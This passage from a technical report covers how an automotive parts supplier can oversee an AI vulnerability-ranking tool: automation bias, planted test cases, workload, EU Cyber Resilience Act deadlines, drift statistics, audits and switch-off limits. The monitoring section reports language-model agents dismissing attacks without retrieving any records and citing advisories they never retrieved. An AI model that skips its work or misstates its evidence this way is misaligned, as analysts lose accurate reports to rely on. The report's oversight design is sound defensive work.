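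The effect on the supplier could be substantial. At GPT-5.5's rates, the tool clears 1,854 of the 2,000 matches, including 27 that are affected. If analysts reviewed every cleared match and erred as often as in the phishing trial, they would catch about 15 of the 27 with the verdicts visible and 22 with them hidden. But hiding the verdicts would also increase the number of unaffected matches they wrongly flag from about 256 to 640. Phishing emails are much quicker to judge than vulnerabilities, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

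Other studies suggest that training and familiarity help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task, and the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without it all had experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine with it used paid online workers who had no stake in the outcome.

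Analysts can also distrust AI too much. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between repairs for security flaws. Participants who learned that a language model had written the repair they preferred tended to switch to the human-written one, regardless of technical merit.

The closest look at daily work comes from a university's security operations centre, where Banstola, Irving and colleagues built an AI assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examines 108 cases from six analysts. The analysts used the assistant's text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%, so they weren't just approving whatever it wrote. They removed its recommended action in 34 cases and its stated uncertainty in 26, and they never added a recommended action.

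Many of these changes were probably right. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless, and 15 of those came from a kind of network connection that is normal among students. The assistant had no access to that information. But nobody checked the analysts' verdicts independently, so the study can't show how often they removed a justified warning. The supplier should keep the tool's original uncertainty labels in the record even if the analyst disagrees with them.

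### Keeping the review real

Some evidence supports having people judge a case before they see the tool's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which this and similar measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

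AI advice still influences people who make their own judgement before seeing it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI, and 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The supplier should therefore save the analyst's first judgement and require a reason for any change from "affected" to "not affected".

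To test whether analysts are still checking the tool's verdicts, the supplier can copy Bono's method and plant five cases a quarter in which the tool gives a false "not affected" verdict with a believable reason. Analysts should know that such cases exist, and someone must remove them before a VEX statement goes out. If analysts caught 17 of the 20 cases planted in a year, their true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, so the supplier can detect a serious problem this way but not a slight decline. Reviewing planted cases also leaves analysts less time for real ones.

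A second reviewer helps only if either person can keep a case open. Suppose each reviewer recognises 83% of the flaws that the tool wrongly clears, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them recognises a flaw is 1 − 0.17², or 97%. If both had to object to keep the case open, the chance of catching the flaw would be 0.83², or 69%. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, particularly if the second can see the first one's answer, so they should work separately.

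A person who can only dismiss the tool's warnings can reduce false alarms but can't catch attacks the tool missed. In a simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), an analyst who was right 90% of the time reviewed either a few alerts or all of them. Reviewing all of them cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also lowered detection from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analyst sometimes dismissed real attacks. The supplier's analysts therefore need time to review cases the tool cleared as well as those it flagged.

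Analysts must also be free to overrule the tool, and in practice that freedom depends on how much work overruling takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. Raising a case should therefore take one click. Dismissing a safety-related case should need a second person, since Banstola and colleagues found that analysts mostly used their discretion to do less. The supplier also shouldn't reward analysts for agreeing with the tool or for closing cases quickly.

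A tool that sometimes withholds its advice may change how people treat the advice it does give. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues on personal finance decisions, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received when the AI stayed silent on some questions. People less confident in their expertise tended to accept less. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so greater acceptance was an improvement. At the supplier, greater acceptance could also make experienced analysts less likely to question an error that the tool presents with confidence.

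### The hours this takes

At an assumed 80 euros an hour, the supplier's 400-euro review takes five hours, so its 100 full studies take 500 hours, or about a quarter of a year's work for one analyst. The table also includes invented numbers of escalated cases and counts each case once. The 30-minute figure from VEX-Bench is a low estimate for a car part. Closing a case takes twice as many working hours because two people review it.

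| Trigger | Cases a quarter | Hours at 30 minutes | Hours at five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of exploitation | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Possible physical harm | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| Missing or old data | 600 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Disagreement between methods | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| Unlike the test cases | 60 | 30 | 300 |
| Proposal to close a safety-related case | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 465 | 4,650 |

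Even the low estimate uses almost all of the 500 hours, and full studies would need more than nine analysts. The supplier could start with a ten-minute look at each of the 900 cases, which would take 150 hours and leave 350 for 70 full studies. Ten minutes is an assumption; it should be enough to decide which cases to study, but not to close one in which someone could be injured. A second analyst would raise the number of full studies from 70 to 170 and cost 40,000 euros a quarter.

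A full workload also makes the time limits impossible to keep. In a standard queueing model with one analyst and cases that arrive at random, the average wait is

length of a study × load / (1 − load)

A five-hour study waits an average of five working hours at 50% load and 45 hours, more than a working week, at 90%. The supplier must either leave some of its analysts' time unplanned or let urgent cases interrupt other work. Time pressure also affects quality. In the pathology study, experts followed wrong advice about equally often with and without it, but their errors were larger when they were under pressure.

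### Legal deadlines

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements (hardware and software that can connect to a device or network). Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. The Act requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They file each report once, on a shared platform, and it goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

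| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

Most of the invented supplier's products are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that the Act does not apply to products covered by Regulation 2019/2144, the EU's safety rules for approving vehicles and the systems, components and separate technical units intended for them. The law firm CMS likewise says ECU software in an approved vehicle falls under that regulation and UN Regulation No. 155. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber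 Resilience Act*, the Act also excludes spare parts that replace identical components and follow the same specifications.

The exemption doesn't cover everything a parts supplier might sell. Automotive IQ's *Article 2(2)(c) Exempts Your Vehicle From the EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the practical test as whether the item was part of the vehicle's approved configuration. A tracking box that a fleet owner adds later falls under the Act, as do diagnostic tools and charging equipment. If the supplier sells its telematics unit both to carmakers and as a kit for older vans, the same flaw could require a report to ENISA for the kit but not for the factory-fitted unit. This test comes from the trade press, and the Commission's FAQs aren't binding, so the supplier should get legal advice on each product it sells separately.

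The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability, and it has little control over when that happens. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a customer complaint or a media report can start this period, and that the duty continues after support for a product ends. The Act covers any such vulnerability in the product, so on a cautious reading, a KEV entry for a library inside the van kit counts even if nobody has attacked a van. A supplier might argue that an automatic alert at night doesn't make the company aware until someone reads it, but relying on that argument would be unwise.

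The first report doesn't have to be complete. In its July 2026 guidance, quoted by TechTarget, the Commission expects manufacturers to update their notifications as they learn more. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also report it to the component's maker or maintainer. Parts suppliers may therefore receive more direct reports from customers outside the car industry, and will have to send such reports to their own suppliers for any products the Act covers.

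For factory-fitted parts, the contract sets the deadline for telling the carmaker. Grimm and colleagues recommend that the cybersecurity interface agreement specify which information the companies share and how. The agreement should also set a deadline in hours and name a contact who answers at weekends. The carmaker may also need the supplier's records for its yearly report to the approval authority.

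### One case, hour by hour

Suppose the supplier sells the telematics unit to three carmakers, whose contracts require notice of an exploited flaw within 24, 48 and 72 hours respectively. It also sells the van kit, which connects to the supplier's own server. The tool had cleared the message-library flaw because both servers check who is connecting. On a Friday at 15:00, the flaw appears in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog.

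| Hour | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday 15:00 | The KEV entry triggers escalation. The tool pages the security lead and records the time. |
| 1 | Friday 16:00 | The lead responds and calls an analyst, who starts work without seeing the tool's verdict. |
| 3 | Friday 18:00 | The analyst finds the flawed version in both products and a path to it through each server, then opens the tool's verdict and overrules it. |
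| 4 | Friday 19:00 | The lead declares both products affected and has engineers check the supplier's server for signs of an attack. |
| 6 | Friday 21:00 | The lead notifies all three carmakers and asks them to check their servers. |
| 8 | Friday 23:00 | A safety engineer approves limiting the van kit's data connection, after confirming that emergency calls still work. |
| 20 | Saturday 11:00 | The lead files the early warning for the van kit and lists the EU countries where the supplier has sold it. |
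| 48 | Sunday 15:00 | The server logs show no break-in. Engineers replace the server's keys as a precaution. |
| 70 | Monday 13:00 | The lead files the fuller notification, with the nature of the flaw and the measures taken so far. |

The supplier releases an update for the van kit on day 20, so the final report is due by day 34. The factory-fitted units get an update later, after the carmakers finish their own tests.

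The lead starts containment before the analysis is complete. Grimm and colleagues point out that under ISO/SAE 21434 a company can begin incident handling only from within vulnerability handling, although stopping an attack may be more urgent than finding the flaw it exploits. The safety engineer's approval also matters because a hasty disconnection could block the emergency call that the supplier is trying to protect.

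If the tool had only moved the case to the top of Monday's list, an analyst might have opened it at 9:00, 66 hours after the KEV entry. Counted from that entry, the early warning would already have been 42 hours late, and the supplier would have had six hours left to prepare the fuller notification. The supplier would also have missed its contractual deadlines for notifying two of the three carmakers.

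## How to monitor the tool after it goes into use

An acceptance test measures how well the tool ranked vulnerabilities from one period. After that, the supplier has to notice for itself if the tool gets worse, which is difficult because nobody normally reopens the cases the tool clears. No automotive supplier appears to have published monitoring results for a ranking tool. The available methods come from banking, healthcare and general IT, and the closest system in daily use is at Siemens Healthineers, the medical device maker.

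### What the supplier can measure at once

| Measure | When the supplier knows it | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of each input | Same day | A failed download or an old record | Whether a fresh record is correct |
| Share of components the scanner could not look up | Same day | Missing or unreadable identifiers | Components missing from the SBOM |
| Mix of inputs and scores | Weekly | New kinds of vulnerability, or a changed score | Whether the verdicts are right |
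| Cases cleared without evidence | Same day | Skipped work | Bad reasoning from good evidence |
| Share of verdicts that analysts overrule | Weeks | Growing disagreement | Mistakes in cases nobody opens |
| Misses found by audit | Weeks to months | Wrong verdicts | Vulnerabilities the scanner never matched |
| Exploitation | Months | Real attacks | Attacks nobody records |

The easiest checks show whether the tool did its work at all. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examined language models that sort security alerts in general IT. The models wrongly dismissed 602 attacks, 211 of them without retrieving a single record. Of all the alerts they dismissed without retrieving a record, 18% were attacks. The supplier can spot such dismissals the same day and send every one to an analyst.

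*SCARVA* describes a similar fault in agents that judge whether a vulnerability affects software. In 9 of 32 assessments of affected software, the agent examined a newer, patched version and wrongly concluded that the product was unaffected. A simple program could catch this by comparing the version in the agent's log with the version in the SBOM.

*SCARVA* also used a separate language model to compare the agent's claims with its log. In two cases, this model found no record that the agent had retrieved the advisory it cited. This would be a useful daily check, but *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025) warns that a model used for monitoring can drift too, and that its errors carry over into the results. Analysts therefore need to recheck some of its judgements.

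The overruling rate needs a baseline. If analysts review 100 verdicts a quarter and normally overrule 10, they would overrule 16 or more by chance in about 4% of quarters, so 16 is a reasonable point at which to investigate. A fall to 4 or fewer is just as suspicious, because the analysts may have stopped checking.

Staff changes can also affect the rate. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which tracks human ratings of a conversational AI system, adjusts for differences between reviewers so that lower ratings from a stricter new reviewer aren't mistaken for a fault in the system.

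### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index to check whether current loan applicants still resemble the ones behind their credit model. The supplier can use it to compare this quarter's matches with those in the acceptance test. It sorts both sets into the same groups, or bins, and adds up one term per bin:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

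Here is an example with three products:

| Product | Old share | New share | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infotainment unit | 70% | 80% | 0.10 × ln(0.80 / 0.70) = 0.013 |
| Telematics unit | 25% | 17% | −0.08 × ln(0.17 / 0.25) = 0.031 |
| Brake controller | 5% | 3% | −0.02 × ln(0.03 / 0.05) = 0.010 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.054 |

If nothing changes, the index is zero. No term can be negative, so a rise in one bin never cancels a fall in another.

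By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites research that criticises these limits because they ignore the number of cases and bins. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the size of index to expect from chance. With B bins and samples of n and m cases, it averages about

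(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With the supplier's three bins and 2,000 matches in each sample, the index would average 0.002 if nothing had changed. Based on the chi-square distribution, it would exceed 0.006 only 5% of the time. The example's 0.054 is therefore a real change, although it is below the rule of thumb's threshold of 0.1. With ten bins and only 200 cases in each sample, the rule would instead produce false alarms, because chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases per sample and an expected count of at least 5 in every bin.

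The formula assumes that cases are independent, but a week with many newly reported flaws in a web browser can add a hundred matches at once. The supplier should therefore expect a false alarm rate above 5% and treat a high index as a reason to look for a cause. In the example, the telematics unit has 160 fewer matches than before. Researchers may have reported fewer flaws in its software, or the scanner may have stopped reading part of its component list.

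*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small bin can also dominate the result. If a rare weakness type grew from 2 matches to 40 out of 2,000, that bin alone would contribute 0.057, more than the whole index in the example. An empty bin makes the formula unusable because it means dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. The supplier can merge small bins or use a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which still works when a bin is empty in one sample. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations with 200 cases per sample, the divergence detected 27% of real changes and the stability index detected 32%, so neither is reliable with so few cases.

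The index also can't detect a change in how dangerous a given kind of flaw is, because the mix of matches stays the same.

### Why cleared cases need a random audit

Later attacks are the most convincing evidence that the tool missed a vulnerability, but they are too rare to use for monitoring, as they were for the acceptance test. At the 2025 rates in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, a top 100 chosen by EPSS would contain 0.8 matches on average that enter KEV within 180 days. In more than 40% of quarters it would contain none, even if the ranking was sound. A prompt repair can also prevent the attack that would have confirmed the tool's ranking.

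Analysts' own verdicts arrive sooner. Analysts find false alarms by studying flagged cases, but to find misses they have to study a random sample of cleared cases. If they chose the cases that looked doubtful, they would mostly check those where the tool's confidence was low and overlook its high-confidence mistakes.

At GPT-5.5's error rates in VEX-Bench, the tool would clear 1,854 of the 2,000 matches, including 27 misses. A tool with that many misses would have only about a 1% chance of passing the acceptance test of 300 cleared cases without a miss. Suppose, then, that a better tool passed and has since slipped to this level. The chance that a random sample of n cleared cases contains none of the misses is about

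(1 − 27 / 1,854)^n

An audit of 100 cases has a 23% chance of finding no misses. The supplier needs to audit about 200 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one, or about 255 if the auditors recognise only 80% of the misses they see.

At the VEX-Bench annotators' pace of half an hour per case, 200 audits would take 100 hours, a fifth of the analysts' time. If each audit took five hours, they would take 1,000 hours, twice the time the analysts have. The supplier could instead audit 50 cases a quarter, but it would then have a 48% chance of finding nothing in any one quarter and would need about a year to be confident of noticing the decline.

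The result is also imprecise. Three misses in 200 cases scale up to about 28 among all 1,854, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 80. That is enough to show that something is wrong, but not whether the tool is slightly better or worse than last quarter.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. The researchers had built a screen to find vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents, and they checked a random sample of 200 add-ons that it had excluded. One was vulnerable, which shows only that the miss rate was probably below 2.4%. They also sampled different groups of add-ons separately and scaled up each group's rate. This gave an estimate of 39 misses, with a range of 24 to 64, suggesting that the screen had found about 89% of the vulnerable add-ons.

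### Sampling safety-related products more heavily

Error rates can differ widely between groups of vulnerabilities. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly dismissed 22% of the real vulnerabilities in a standard set of test programs, but only 1.1% of those involving SQL injection. It did far worse on weaknesses that can't be judged without knowledge beyond the code, such as whether an encryption algorithm is strong enough. A supplier that audited only injection flaws would have greatly underestimated the agent's overall error rate.

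The supplier should therefore audit a larger share of the cases where a miss could injure someone. Suppose 354 of the 1,854 cleared cases concern the telematics unit or the brake controller. A random sample of 200 cleared cases would include about 38 of them. If the 354 contained five misses, those 38 audits would have a 56% chance of finding none. Auditing 100 of the 354 would reduce that chance to 19%.

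The overall estimate then needs a correction, because the sample no longer has the same mix as the cleared cases. Each miss counts for the number of cleared cases that one audited case represents:

| | Safety-related products | Infotainment unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared cases | 354 | 1,500 |
| Audited cases | 100 | 100 |
| Misses found | 4 | 1 |
| Weight of each miss | 354 / 100 = 3.54 | 1,500 / 100 = 15 |
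| Estimated misses | 14 | 15 |

The estimated total is 29 misses. Without the weights, the supplier would scale up the 5 misses found in 200 audits to 46 and think the tool much worse than it is. The infotainment figure is now less certain, since one more miss in that sample would have doubled it. This is acceptable because the supplier gets better information about the parts that can hurt people.

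### The Brier score

If the tool gives probabilities, the audited cases also show whether those probabilities are right. The supplier can use the same Brier score as the EPSS developers. For N cases, with p as the tool's probability that a case is affected and y as 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, it is

(1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Suppose the tool gave four cases probabilities of 80%, 30%, 2% and 2%, and only the first and last turned out to be affected. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09, 0.0004 and 0.96, and their average is 0.27. Most of it comes from the last case, where the tool was confident and wrong.

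The score means little without a baseline. If 5% of matches are affected, a tool that gave every match a 5% probability would score 0.0475. If the supplier's tool went from a score of 0.030 to 0.045, it would be barely better than this constant guess. Analysts can't tell from the score alone whether the tool has become overconfident or worse at separating affected matches from unaffected ones, so they should also check what share of the matches rated at about 10%, for example, were affected. The audit weights apply to this check too.

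The score is not very useful for events as rare as a KEV listing, because a tool can do well by giving every CVE a low probability. It also does not suit a tool that only answers "affected" or "not affected". Empirical Security argues that making a language model's probabilities reliable would be costly. For a model that gives only verdicts, the supplier can track the miss rate and the false alarm rate instead.

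### Change control

None of these measures explains a change unless the supplier knows what the tool was using at the time. For every ranking, it should save:

- the model's exact version, the prompt and the search settings;
- the date or version of each input, and a copy of the input itself;
- who assigned each CVSS score, and the rule for breaking ties;
- the tool's verdict and evidence, and the analyst's decision.

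The copy matters because the supplier can't always reconstruct old data. For six CVEs, Martinuz and Ceravolo found that the NVD's current severity data did not match its change history, and no entry in that history showed when the data had changed. They stored their own inputs with hashes, which are short codes that reveal any later change to the data.

Alpay and Alpay attach an "evidence certificate" to each score. The certificate for a 2022 flaw in a VMware product gives the flaw's risk (0.36), its rank (33rd), the decision date and five dated pieces of evidence from official records and a disclosure site. An analyst can challenge any item, or notice that a high rank rests on a single source that someone might have faked. Alpay and Alpay did not test whether certificates help analysts make better decisions.

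Before any update, the supplier should run the new version on a fixed set of cases with known answers. VEX-Bench, by Shi and colleagues, is a good model because its 35 projects range from about 10,000 to 4 million lines of code. The supplier's own set should also contain C code, and it should stay private so that model developers can't train on it. The automotive CVEs in *When to Trust the Map* can't replace this set because their expert labels don't show whether a product is affected.

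A fixed set detects large failures better than small ones. Suppose it has 40 affected cases, and the new version misses four that the old one found but finds one that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this bad would occur about one time in five. The analysts should examine the four lost cases individually, since they may have a common cause, such as a programming language that the new version handles badly. They should also count refusals, because a new version may have stricter safety filters. Each quarter they can add the misses found in recent audits to the set, and report the old and new cases separately so that results stay comparable.

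If the new version passes, it should run beside the old one for a few weeks while only the old one affects the ranking. Some difference between successive lists is normal. When Martinuz and Ceravolo compared lists made 7 and 30 days after publication, 13% to 15% of the EPSS list and 20% to 25% of the CVSS list had changed. But the two versions of the tool receive the same data on the same day, so a difference of that size between them would come from the update. Analysts can then study the cases the two versions rank differently.

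Old cases need a new ranking whenever their evidence changes, for example when someone publishes attack code, corrects a CVE record or releases a new software build. The system that Ghosh and colleagues built at Siemens Healthineers runs daily and evaluates both past and new vulnerability notices for each product. A supplier can recalculate expected harm every day with very little computation, and rerun the language model only for cases whose code or CVE record has changed.

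### Official guidance

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST's latest report on the subject, surveys problems more than it gives instructions. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society more widely. These categories are a useful checklist. Audits and the stability index belong to the first, data age to the second and overruling to the third.

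Rao and colleagues give no numerical limits. They list performance baselines and thresholds as a gap, and they name drift detection and late or missing correct answers as obstacles. How often to monitor is still an open question. Their report mainly concerns generative AI, so it applies better to the language model than to EPSS.

The NIST report calls validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use "nascent". Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a legal commentary, goes further and concludes from the report that there are no validated methods or agreed metrics. It contrasts this with the EU AI Act's binding rules on monitoring after a system goes on the market. Those rules apply to high-risk systems, which the ranking tool probably isn't. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to monitor their vehicles for vulnerabilities, but has no rules for checking an AI tool that a supplier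 uses to do so.

### When to warn, restrict or stop

The supplier therefore has to set its own limits, and should do so before it sees the results. If there is a warning, someone investigates. If the tool's use is restricted, it may gather evidence and move cases up the ranking, but may not move them down or close them. If the tool is off, the team uses a fallback.

| Measure | Warning | Narrower use | Off | Basis |
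|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of public data | 12 hours | 1 day | 7 days | KEV data support a limit well under a week; the exact times are judgement |
| Test component with a known vulnerability | None | None | Scanner fails to report it | Judgement |
| Stability index for the three products | 0.006 | 0.25 | Never for this alone | Warning: calculation; 0.25: rule of thumb from banking |
| Misses in 200 random audits | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2: calculation; the others are judgement |
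| Missed flaw that could injure someone | None | None | 1, for that product | Judgement |
| Verdicts overruled, out of 100 | 16 or more, or 4 or fewer | 25 | 40 | Warning: calculation; the others are judgement |

The limit of two misses balances the risk of a false alarm against the risk of a late one. If the tool's true miss rate is 0.15%, the chance of finding two or more misses in 200 audits is only about 4%. If the rate has risen to about 1.5%, as in the 27 misses in 1,854, the chance is 79%. Someone still has to judge which miss rate is acceptable. The calculation assumes a simple random sample, so a supplier that audits safety-related products more heavily needs a separate limit for each group.

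Using several measures at once increases the chance of a false alarm. Seven independent measures that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time would together produce at least one 30% of the time. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead aimed for a combined false alarm rate of 5% across seven measures, and found a rate of 4.5% when it checked them on held-back data. The supplier can set and check a combined rate in the same way once it has a year or so of records. Until then, most of its limits will be based on judgement, and it should label them as such.

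The security lead on call should be allowed to switch the tool off without asking a manager. The team can then fall back on the simple rule that did best in the acceptance test, such as ranking KEV entries first and the rest by EPSS multiplied by the harm rating for the product. A small program can produce this ranked list every day, so it is ready when the team needs it. Twice a year, the analysts should work from the list for a full week, which would cover about 150 new matches if there are 2,000 a quarter. They may find that only the tool's account has access to the component lists, or that nobody remembers how to break ties.

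Switching off the language model doesn't help if the data is at fault, because the fallback uses the same CVE records and component lists, so the supplier has to repair the data or check the affected products by hand. Before turning the tool back on, the supplier should rerun the fixed set and review the safety-related cases that the tool has cleared since the last clean audit. If that audit was a quarter ago, there would be 354 cases to review, which would take about 177 hours at half an hour each.
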